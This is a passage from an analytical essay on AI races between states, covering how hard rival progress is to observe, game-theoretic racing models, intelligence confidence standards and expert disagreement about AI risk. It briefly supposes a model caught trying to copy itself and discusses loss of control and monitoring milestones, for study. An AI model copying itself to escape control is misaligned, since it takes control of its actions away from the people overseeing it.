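AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a laboratory can also advance through new algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient learning from data. These are harder to watch than buildings and hardware, and satellites can't photograph them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had spent considerably less than American developers and used much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, even though DeepSeek had published R1 openly.

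The two powers also differ in what they can learn about each other. The commentary describes security at Western laboratories as "shockingly lax", which helps Chinese spies, while Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese firms increasingly release open models that American analysts can examine. Either government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced, since under MAIM an advanced programme invites sabotage.

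Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, can't settle disagreements about how far a rival has got. A score reflects the version a developer chose to submit and its performance on tasks chosen beforehand. A developer can raise the score by training on similar tasks without making the model much more capable in general, and a developer who wanted to look weak could submit an older model.

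### Overestimates and underestimates

In AI Frontiers' example of a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. This mistake could lead to unprovoked sabotage. In its example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and Washington fails to respond.

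In the position case in the first section, state A overestimated B's systems. Suppose A instead underestimates them, placing B at 85 when it is at 105. With the danger threshold still at 110 and the same spreads, A estimates the risk at 0.08 and B estimates it at 0.31. A doesn't realize that B is running a risk that could ruin them both, so it won't ask B to stop.

The best-documented overestimate is the American "missile gap" of the 1950s. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Khrushchev hoped the United States would give up the race, but it sped up instead. When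 it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

The United States learned in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet missile force, but it still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles of its own by 1965. The false estimate may explain the hurry at the start, but not the whole build-up. By then both sides had missile programmes, and each programme gave the other side a real reason to continue.

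Underestimating a rival's progress tends to do harm later, when the state discovers its mistake and rushes to catch up. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but thought it less advanced than it was, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower reversed course, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within about four months. If the technology had been one that could escape control, this would have been a bad time to start rushing, because the United States would not have used the earlier years, when it felt less pressure, to work on safety.

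An underestimate can also prevent a race, at least for a while. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, all in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this secrecy is one reason its rivals did not start their own programmes. So it isn't obvious that states would be safer if each knew exactly what the other had. Researchers have used several models to study this question directly.

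### When knowing the rival's capability raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

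They compare three situations. In one, no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. In another, each team knows only its own ("private information"). In the last, every team knows everyone's ("public information"). Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more and corner-cutting matter less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

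| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when the teams have no information. With public information, close races are dangerous because the leader takes precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it takes precautions of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When skill matters a lot, two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in skill, so public information is more dangerous than private information in the bottom two rows.

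The paper's main finding, that information raises the risk, is therefore firmest for a situation that states can't really choose, because a government knows a good deal about its own laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance by arguing that AI researchers knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI was or which route would lead there. That was fair in 2013 but is doubtful now. For a government deciding whether to open its laboratories, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, where the effect of information on risk depends on the circumstances.

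Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this set-up but drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, a state with a given lead in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where m is what they call decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and when m is 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. A low m describes a technology where luck still matters a great deal, and a high m one where everybody knows what has to be done and the better-resourced side will get there first.

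When capabilities are revealed, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, because the outcome is no longer in much doubt, while rivals who discover that they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. If m is low, a slightly better performance barely changes who wins, so close rivals gain little from cutting corners. The calming effect on distant rivals then outweighs the added risk from close ones, and public information is safer than private information. If m is high, even small gains in performance affect who wins, and public information is more dangerous than private information. In the main illustration, where capability can reach 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two when m is about 6.

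Their history of the atomic bomb suggests that m rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists from rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in open journals. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent vastly more money to build one faster.

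How decisive an AI race is depends on what happens near the finish. If AI systems began to improve their successors rapidly, in what is called an intelligence recursion, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and the race would be very decisive (a very high m). A government that fears this has a reason to want to see into the rival's laboratories, but also a reason to worry about what it will itself do if it finds that the two are level. In a plain-language summary of an earlier version of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too strongly on any one model, including their own.

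Neither of these models contains a danger threshold. The risk comes entirely from the precautions the racers skip, and "capability" means strength relative to the other side. The models can therefore show how beliefs about the rival affect haste, but not what happens when a state misjudges how near the rival is to losing control.

### When a laggard gambles

A state that believes it is behind can wait until it understands the technology better, or take the risk of deploying what it has. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard waits if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for the advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

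A calculation with invented numbers shows why hostility matters so much. Suppose the laggard counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of 0.3, and is sure to lose if it waits. If deploying now carries a 20% chance of disaster, it is better than waiting only if it also gives the laggard at least a 47% chance of winning. The required chance of winning falls to 13% if a rival's victory counts as a loss of 0.6, and to about 2.2% if it counts as 0.9.

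A laggard acts on the gap it believes in, so either overestimating or underestimating its rival can lead it to gamble. A state that has drawn level but overestimates its rival may take a desperate risk when it could have competed more safely. A state so far behind that it would give up if it knew may underestimate the leader and think that one reckless step could win. Telling a laggard that it has nearly caught up therefore calms a race only if the laggard concludes that it no longer needs to gamble, and not that a lucky win is now within reach.

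### Hidden progress and a moving threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add a moving safety threshold back into the race. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed v, below 1, so a firm at full speed will eventually pass it and then get further ahead of it.

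Let D be how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard λ, the rate at which a disaster arrives, is then

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + f(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in danger at the threshold. The function f starts at zero and never falls as D grows, but each further step adds no more danger than the one before. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain unsafe until safety research catches up.

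Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms can race, or they can "pace", which means staying level with the threshold as it advances. Which of these is stable depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold as attractive as it is under the true hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
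|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Racing; the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| From (1 − v)(α − β) to (1 − v)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − v)α | Pacing; permanent racing is not stable |

Racing raises each firm's speed by 1 − v. When both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, safety isn't worth the lost growth, even when both firms slow down together. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − v)α, because its rival grows regardless, so it slows down alone only if the hazard is higher than this larger amount.

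In the paper's example of the middle region, α is 2, β is 1 and v is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. One firm has a small lead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's starting profit, while slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore races, because doing so is worth about 1.5% more, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

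Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can see exactly what the other has. They then suppose that a new model stays inside the laboratory for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. During this lag the model earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival, so a firm that has agreed to pace can race in secret. By the time the rival sees the first sign, the cheating firm has built up a lead of (1 − v) times the lag, which the rival cannot undo by racing in response.

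If the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, pacing fails however short the lag. If it is above the upper boundary, pacing can work with any lag. If it is between the two, and the hazard itself always stays below the upper boundary, pacing works only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3, and a hazard that jumps to 0.9 at the threshold and stays there, their equations put the longest tolerable lag at about 0.61 units of time. That is enough for a cheat to build a hidden lead of 0.30 and raise its profits by about 84%. If the hazard is 0.6 instead, the limit falls to about 0.09.

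Both firms in this example know where the threshold is, how fast it is rising and how the hazard depends on it. They fail to cooperate only because neither can see quickly enough what the other has built. Two governments could therefore still race after settling every disagreement described in the previous section.

Governments that had not settled those disagreements would be worse off, because one could see reaching a certain level of capability as a broken promise while the other considered that level safe.

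An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), allows the threshold to be unknown, but both firms assign the same probabilities to where it might be. A firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The first firm to stop loses ground to its rival while the danger continues. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever becomes stable, and disaster is then certain.

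With fast enough news, the firms always stop eventually. But if each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, faster news can make things worse. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so one that would otherwise have stopped unconditionally may be tempted to wait. Faster news can therefore eliminate an outcome in which both stop at once, until a further improvement restores it.

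### When a warning reveals progress

Ding points out that when a laboratory warns others about a danger it has discovered in its own model, a competitor learns that the danger is real and that somebody has built a system advanced enough to reveal it. After Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding finds no proof that the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but notes that OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

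In Ding's model, a laboratory that has verified evidence of a hazard chooses between a public warning and silence. The warning helps outside defenders, for instance by letting them patch vulnerable software. The rival then decides whether to speed up. Confirmed danger makes speeding up less attractive, but the thought that the other laboratory is ahead makes it more attractive, provided that the rival still has a chance to catch up. (If the lead looked unbeatable, the news would discourage it.)

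With Ding's illustrative numbers, the rival speeds up if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the sender of a warning is advanced. Among laboratories that have found a hazard, 70% are advanced, so the rival would speed up after a warning if all of these laboratories were equally likely to issue one. But advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they are more likely to keep quiet. In one case, 18% of them issue a warning, compared with 28% of the less advanced laboratories. This lowers the chance that a sender is advanced to exactly 60%, which leaves the rival undecided, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

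The rival learns very little from silence. It initially gives a 22% chance that the other laboratory is advanced, and by Ding's numbers it should lower this only to about 20% if no warning comes. A state would be wrong to take comfort from the absence of alarming news from its rival's laboratories, since the laboratories with the most to report are the least likely to report it.

Warnings still reduce the risk of an accident in this case, but by only 0.024 percentage points. If an outside reward leads more laboratories to issue warnings, the rival may speed up after every one, and the overall risk then rises by 0.077 points. When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders that is somewhat less effective than a public warning, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 points.

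### From firms to states

Ding models firms, as do Fudenberg and Koh, who think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some differences between firms and governments favour restraint. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society. A government presumably does count the deaths of its citizens.

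The lag is a bigger problem for states than for firms. A firm has to deploy a model to earn money from it, so its rival eventually sees the model. A state can use a model for code-breaking, weapons design or further AI research without revealing it. If a rival state can learn of the model only through espionage, it may find out years later or never.

States may also care more about their relative strength than firms do. A rival's gain then hurts a state almost as much as its own gain helps, which brings β close to α in the equations. The lower boundary falls nearly to zero, while the upper one is unchanged. Almost any danger is then enough to make pacing possible, because neither state gains much from a race in which they stay level. But racing remains stable over the same range, so what each state does depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

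Ding's mechanism probably carries over, too. If a government announced that one of its laboratories had nearly lost control of a system, foreign intelligence services would ask what kind of system it was and whether to believe the announcement. In the model, every warning comes with evidence that the rival can trust, but a government may be unwilling to share that evidence if it would reveal how the system works. A warning about loss of control may also give outsiders nothing to patch, so it would lose most of its benefit while still giving the rival a clue about progress.

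### A common measure of capability

Each of these models gives the players a number for capability, but real laboratories have no agreed unit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared metric for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on laboratories to agree on limits for superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

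Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. After pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, OpenAI measures a model's perplexity on internal computer code that it has kept out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that predicting the next fragment is about as hard as choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

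Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would not pass a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing. In his version, the loss measures capability, and the threshold moves as monitoring improves. The proposal would give rivals something more definite to compare than "superintelligence" or "intelligence recursion".

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't directly comparable between companies. The loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A rival that saw only the loss would have judged them equally advanced. Kaplan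 also argued that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this might be more dangerous.

The problem of incomparable scales looks solvable. Laboratories could test their models on a common text that none of them had trained on, though somebody would have to keep it secret from all of them. A measure that also covered later training would be harder to agree on, because it would have to draw on benchmarks that developers can train for. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, while OpenAI's two essays named no outside verifier. States would have an even greater need for an outside verifier, since a government could report an accurate loss for one model while training a better one somewhere else.

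## Confidence: how firmly each side holds its estimates

Even if outside evaluators gave two governments the same accurate figures about each other's systems, one might treat its view of the danger as settled and the other might treat its own as a guess. The spread s in the first section's model represents this difference.

### Probability and confidence

Intelligence agencies try to separate how likely an event is from how well supported that judgment is. The American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203. It defines seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). It treats confidence separately, based on sources, reasoning and gaps in knowledge, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

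The bands are coarse for a danger like loss of control. A government that would accept a 1% risk but not a 4% risk would read the same phrase for both, and Compton's three in a million falls below the lowest band. The directive also never defined its confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies therefore use them inconsistently.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" covers three things: how reliable the available evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how far new information could change the judgment. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that the Syrian site al-Kibar was certainly part of a weapons programme, but he could report this only with low confidence because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush decided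 not to strike. The reactor at the site was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so watching it for longer carried little risk.

The search for Osama bin Laden led to the opposite decision. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama first asked for more intelligence, and ordered the raid months later, when there was no feasible way left to get more. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the analysts had been surer about al-Kibar. The decisions differed because of how much anyone could still learn by waiting. Under MAIM, a state that suspects a rival's project would face the same choice between sabotaging it now and watching it for longer.

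They also tested whether officials respond to these distinctions. In one scenario, 223 mid-career officers and officials at the National War College read that hostages were probably in a certain compound. The stated probability, the description of the evidence, the amount of disagreement among the analysts and the scope for learning more all varied at random. Across this and two similar scenarios, officials were least inclined to wait when the analysts agreed and expected no change in their assessment. Average support for delay was then 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 when the analysts disagreed and expected no change. When the analysts thought their assessment could still change, average support was 5.2 to 5.3, whether or not they agreed.

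The spread s is closest to the range of reasonable opinion. It can be narrow even with very little evidence, if a government began with a strong assumption and never tested it.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, argues against using a single probability, on the grounds that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. If a star meant disaster, a state with a break-even risk of 0.2 would roll the die if it counted only the star it knew about, but not if it counted all the possible ones. The model here uses single probabilities, which simplifies the real problem.

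### When doubt makes both states hold

In the threshold case, A's best guess for the line is 90 and B's is 130. Both are considering a step to 100, and both have a break-even risk of 0.2. If only the spreads change, the results are:

| Spread of both states | Risk A sees | Risk B sees | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.001 | A holds, B steps |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.07 | A holds, B steps |
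| 40 | 0.60 | 0.23 | Both hold |

When the spread is 40, the two states still disagree by 40 points about where the danger begins. B holds anyway, because it can no longer dismiss the possibility that the threshold is much closer than it thinks.

A general rule follows. Suppose a state expects its next step to land a margin m short of the line, and its break-even risk is below one half. Let z be the normal quantile of the break-even risk, which is the point on the bell curve with that share of the curve to its left. The state holds if

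s > m / |z|

For a break-even risk of 0.2, z is −0.84. B's margin is 30, so it holds if its spread exceeds 30/0.84, or about 36. A state with more to lose relative to what it could gain has a lower break-even risk, so less doubt is enough to stop it. B would hold with a spread of just over 18 if its break-even risk were 0.05, about 13 if it were 0.01, and only 7 by Compton's standard.

When the break-even risk is above one half, doubt can make a state less cautious instead. Suppose A values a successful step at 3 and a loss of control at −1, which makes its break-even risk 0.75. With a spread of 10, it estimates the risk at 0.84 and holds back. With a spread of 40, it estimates the risk at 0.60 and takes the step, even though its best guess is still that the step crosses the line. A government that cares about avoiding catastrophe could still have payoffs like these if it thought that holding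 back would mean losing the race and that losing would be almost as bad, since it would then have little to lose by gambling.

Nobody has published a measurement of a government's spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) probably provides the nearest evidence. It asked 339 experts for ranges as well as best guesses on matters such as AI's electricity use and its scores in mathematics. The experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. If variation here means variance, A and B would match that split with spreads of 20, and B would still take the step. This is only an analogy, since the questions weren't about loss of control and a minister hears from far fewer experts.

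People can also give a precise estimate without holding it firmly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked the question, and were much lower when it gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

### How far the same evidence moves each state

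Suppose both states now see a test result, or signal, which suggests that the line is at 100. The test is imperfect and its error has a spread of 20. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, a state moves its best guess towards the signal by the fraction

s² / (s² + 20²)

This is one fifth for a spread of 10 and four fifths for a spread of 40.

| Spread before | A's best guess | B's best guess | Remaining gap | Spread after |
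|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 → 92 | 130 → 124 | 32 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 90 → 98 | 130 → 106 | 8 | 17.9 |

The confident states would need 16 independent signals, all at 100, before their estimates came within 8 points of each other. B would need 47 before it refused the step, and it would presumably have taken the step before receiving that many. By B's own estimates, a test this imperfect had a 9% chance of giving a result of 100 or lower, so B can reasonably attribute the result to bad luck.

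The unsure states also make the same choice when the signal is favorable. If it had been 130, they would have put the risk at 0.11 and 0.05, and both would have gone ahead. Had they been confident, A would still have put the risk at 0.59 and held, while B would have gone ahead.

Two states can estimate the same risk and still respond very differently to news. If one places the line at 130 with a spread of 40, and the other places it at 107.5 with a spread of 10, both put the risk of a step to 100 at 0.23. After a signal at 80, the less confident state would raise its estimate to 0.71, and the more confident one to only 0.41.

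A confident state also has little reason to run the test. With a spread of 10, B would put the chance that a single result would change its decision at less than one in a million. With a spread of 40, B would initially hold, but would see about a two-in-three chance that the result would lead it to go ahead. Even a very unsure state, however, would learn little from a poor test. If the test's error had a spread of 200, B with a spread of 40 would expect its best guess to shift by about 8 points, compared with 36 for the better test.

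These calculations assume that both states read the evidence in the same way. Suppose instead that A and B each put the chance that the line is near at 50%, and then a laboratory catches a model trying to copy itself. A thinks this is three times as likely to happen if the line is near as if it is not. B takes the catch as a sign that the controls work, and thinks it is half as likely if the line is near. A's estimate rises to 75% and B's falls to 33%. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *When do populations polarize?*, argue that the estimates of unbiased people who follow Bayes' rule will often move apart in this way in experiments that others have taken as proof of bias.

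### Aumann's theorem and what it needs

In theory, two rational sides should be able to end a disagreement by telling each other what they believe. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence (their priors), and the probabilities they hold afterwards (their posteriors) are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

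The proof starts with A's estimate, say 30%. If it is common knowledge, A would have the same estimate in every situation consistent with the two sides' common knowledge. The overall probability across those situations is an average of these estimates, so it is also 30%. By the same reasoning, B's estimate equals that overall probability, so it is 30% too.

Two sides can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely situations. Suppose disaster follows in situations 1 and 4, and the true situation is 1. A can tell only that it is 1 or 2, and B can tell only that it is not 4. A therefore puts the risk at a half and B puts it at a third, and each can work out the other's figure. They can still disagree because B can't rule out situation 3, in which A would not know whether B's figure was a third or 100%. If they announced their estimates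 in turn, they would converge. B's announcement of a third would rule out situation 4 for both. If A then repeated "a half", B would rule out situation 3, where A would have said zero, and would move to a half as well.

In another of his examples, two people start with no idea how a coin is weighted. One sees three heads and a tail and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. The other sees one head and three tails and puts it at one third. But somebody who had seen a single toss come up heads would also say two thirds. Neither person knows how many tosses the other's estimate is based on, so each may give more weight to their own estimate. To agree, they would have to keep exchanging revised estimates. Governments that exchanged only probabilities would have the same difficulty.

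Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", and he thought this might count against the assumption of equal priors. It might also mean that they suspect each other of bias. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies further assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. These include common knowledge that both people share a prior and common knowledge of how each revises it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that the obstacles to sharing data can also prevent people from making their honest estimates common knowledge. Two rival security establishments would struggle to meet any of these conditions.

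They could still treat the disagreement as evidence. If both states had judged their spreads of 10 correctly and their errors were independent, their best guesses would differ by 40 points or more in only about 1 in 200 cases. With spreads of 40, this would happen almost half the time. So when two confident states are this far apart, at least one is probably overconfident.

A and B might agree and still take the step. If each gave the other's estimate the same weight as its own, both would settle on 110. With initial spreads of 10, they would then both see a risk of 0.08 and take the step, while with initial spreads of 40 they would see a risk of 0.36 and hold.

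### Sceptics and worriers who talked for eight weeks

People who disagree about AI risk have tried to settle their disagreement under far better conditions than rival governments could expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. It brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with an excellent record at predicting world events. The participants read, made forecasts and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

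At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, these estimates were 0.12% and 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the median sceptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

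The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. The worried group cared most about questions on alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking in practice. Much of the evidence that would change one group's estimates would therefore not change the other's.

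This was a small group, and the organisers chose its members because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the worried participants. But a larger tournament the year before had much the same result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were reasoning by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were, so the two sides did not know each other's beliefs and could not have common knowledge of them.

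Ignorance explains some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. But the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject hardly changed their views. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which mapped the arguments that AI's critics and proponents made on a popular podcast, traces most of the dispute to differences in causal models and forecasts rather than moral values. Similar stubbornness appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and most of the rest said it was complicated.

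Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But accuracy on the 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a government couldn't have used these track records to choose between a sceptical adviser and a worried one.

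Newer surveys suggest that people do revise their estimates as evidence accumulates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that Murphy and colleagues' panel gave nine months apart, in 2025 and 2026. Asking the same people again helps to separate real changes of mind from noise, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. The panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. However, the two groups were not far apart to begin with, and they were rating AI's importance rather than its danger.

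In the panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progressed slowly. Estimates like these should change with evidence about the pace of progress, which two rivals could both observe. But the forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures in time, and evidence on that might come only when the disasters happen.

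### Confidence shown and confidence held

Theorists have also used Aumann's result to question whether people who disagree are being honest. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, starts from the theoretical claim that rational people who share priors and know each other's opinions cannot honestly disagree (summarised in Econlib, 2015). On that view, a lasting dispute means somebody is reasoning badly or not saying what they believe. Different priors are a more innocent explanation, but governments have motives to look surer than they are. A state that seems certain to press ahead may hope its rival will give up, as Khrushchev hoped when he boasted about missiles.

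In the model, suppose B places the line at 130 with a spread of 40. It privately estimates the risk at 0.23 and intends to hold. If it talks as though its spread were 10, A will conclude that B estimates the risk at 0.001 and is about to step. If A is only moderately worried, it may then race, and both states will lose a pause that they would have preferred. A state with a spread of 10 could also claim to be very unsure, encourage its rival to hold, and then take the step itself.

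A government that displays confidence can also mislead itself. In 2002, an American intelligence estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that this could have meant the claim was about 90% likely, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed. Michael Morell, the deputy director who later put the chance of finding bin Laden at 60%, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves how confident they were. ODNI now forbids analysts to shape their assessments to support a policy, but the rule doesn't apply to what a president tells the public or a rival.

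A government's willingness to delay may be better evidence of its confidence than its announcements. If B had a spread of 10, it would see almost no point in another test before taking the step. If it keeps postponing the step to wait for results, it is probably less sure than it sounds. Spending on tests is weaker evidence by itself, because a government might also want them to make its systems work better.

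## Whether shared uncertainty can support mutual caution

Under the spread rule, two governments that are both unsure where the danger begins each have a reason to hold back. In the game from Roussel and colleagues, pausing also becomes easier when neither side can count on winning a sprint. But the spread rule describes one state deciding alone. Most economists who studied groups of countries facing a climate catastrophe with an unknown threshold found that the uncertainty made cooperation harder.

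### Agreeing before anyone knows who gains

The argument that shared uncertainty can support mutual caution comes from the theory of constitutions. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, uses the term "veil of uncertainty" for whatever makes it hard to predict how an agreement will affect one's interests over time. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan had argued that people in this position tend to accept fair rules, because they can't tell which rules would favour them. Behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, people don't know their own role in society. A government behind Young's veil does know its role, but can't tell whether a limit on AI would deprive it of a victory or save it from a defeat.

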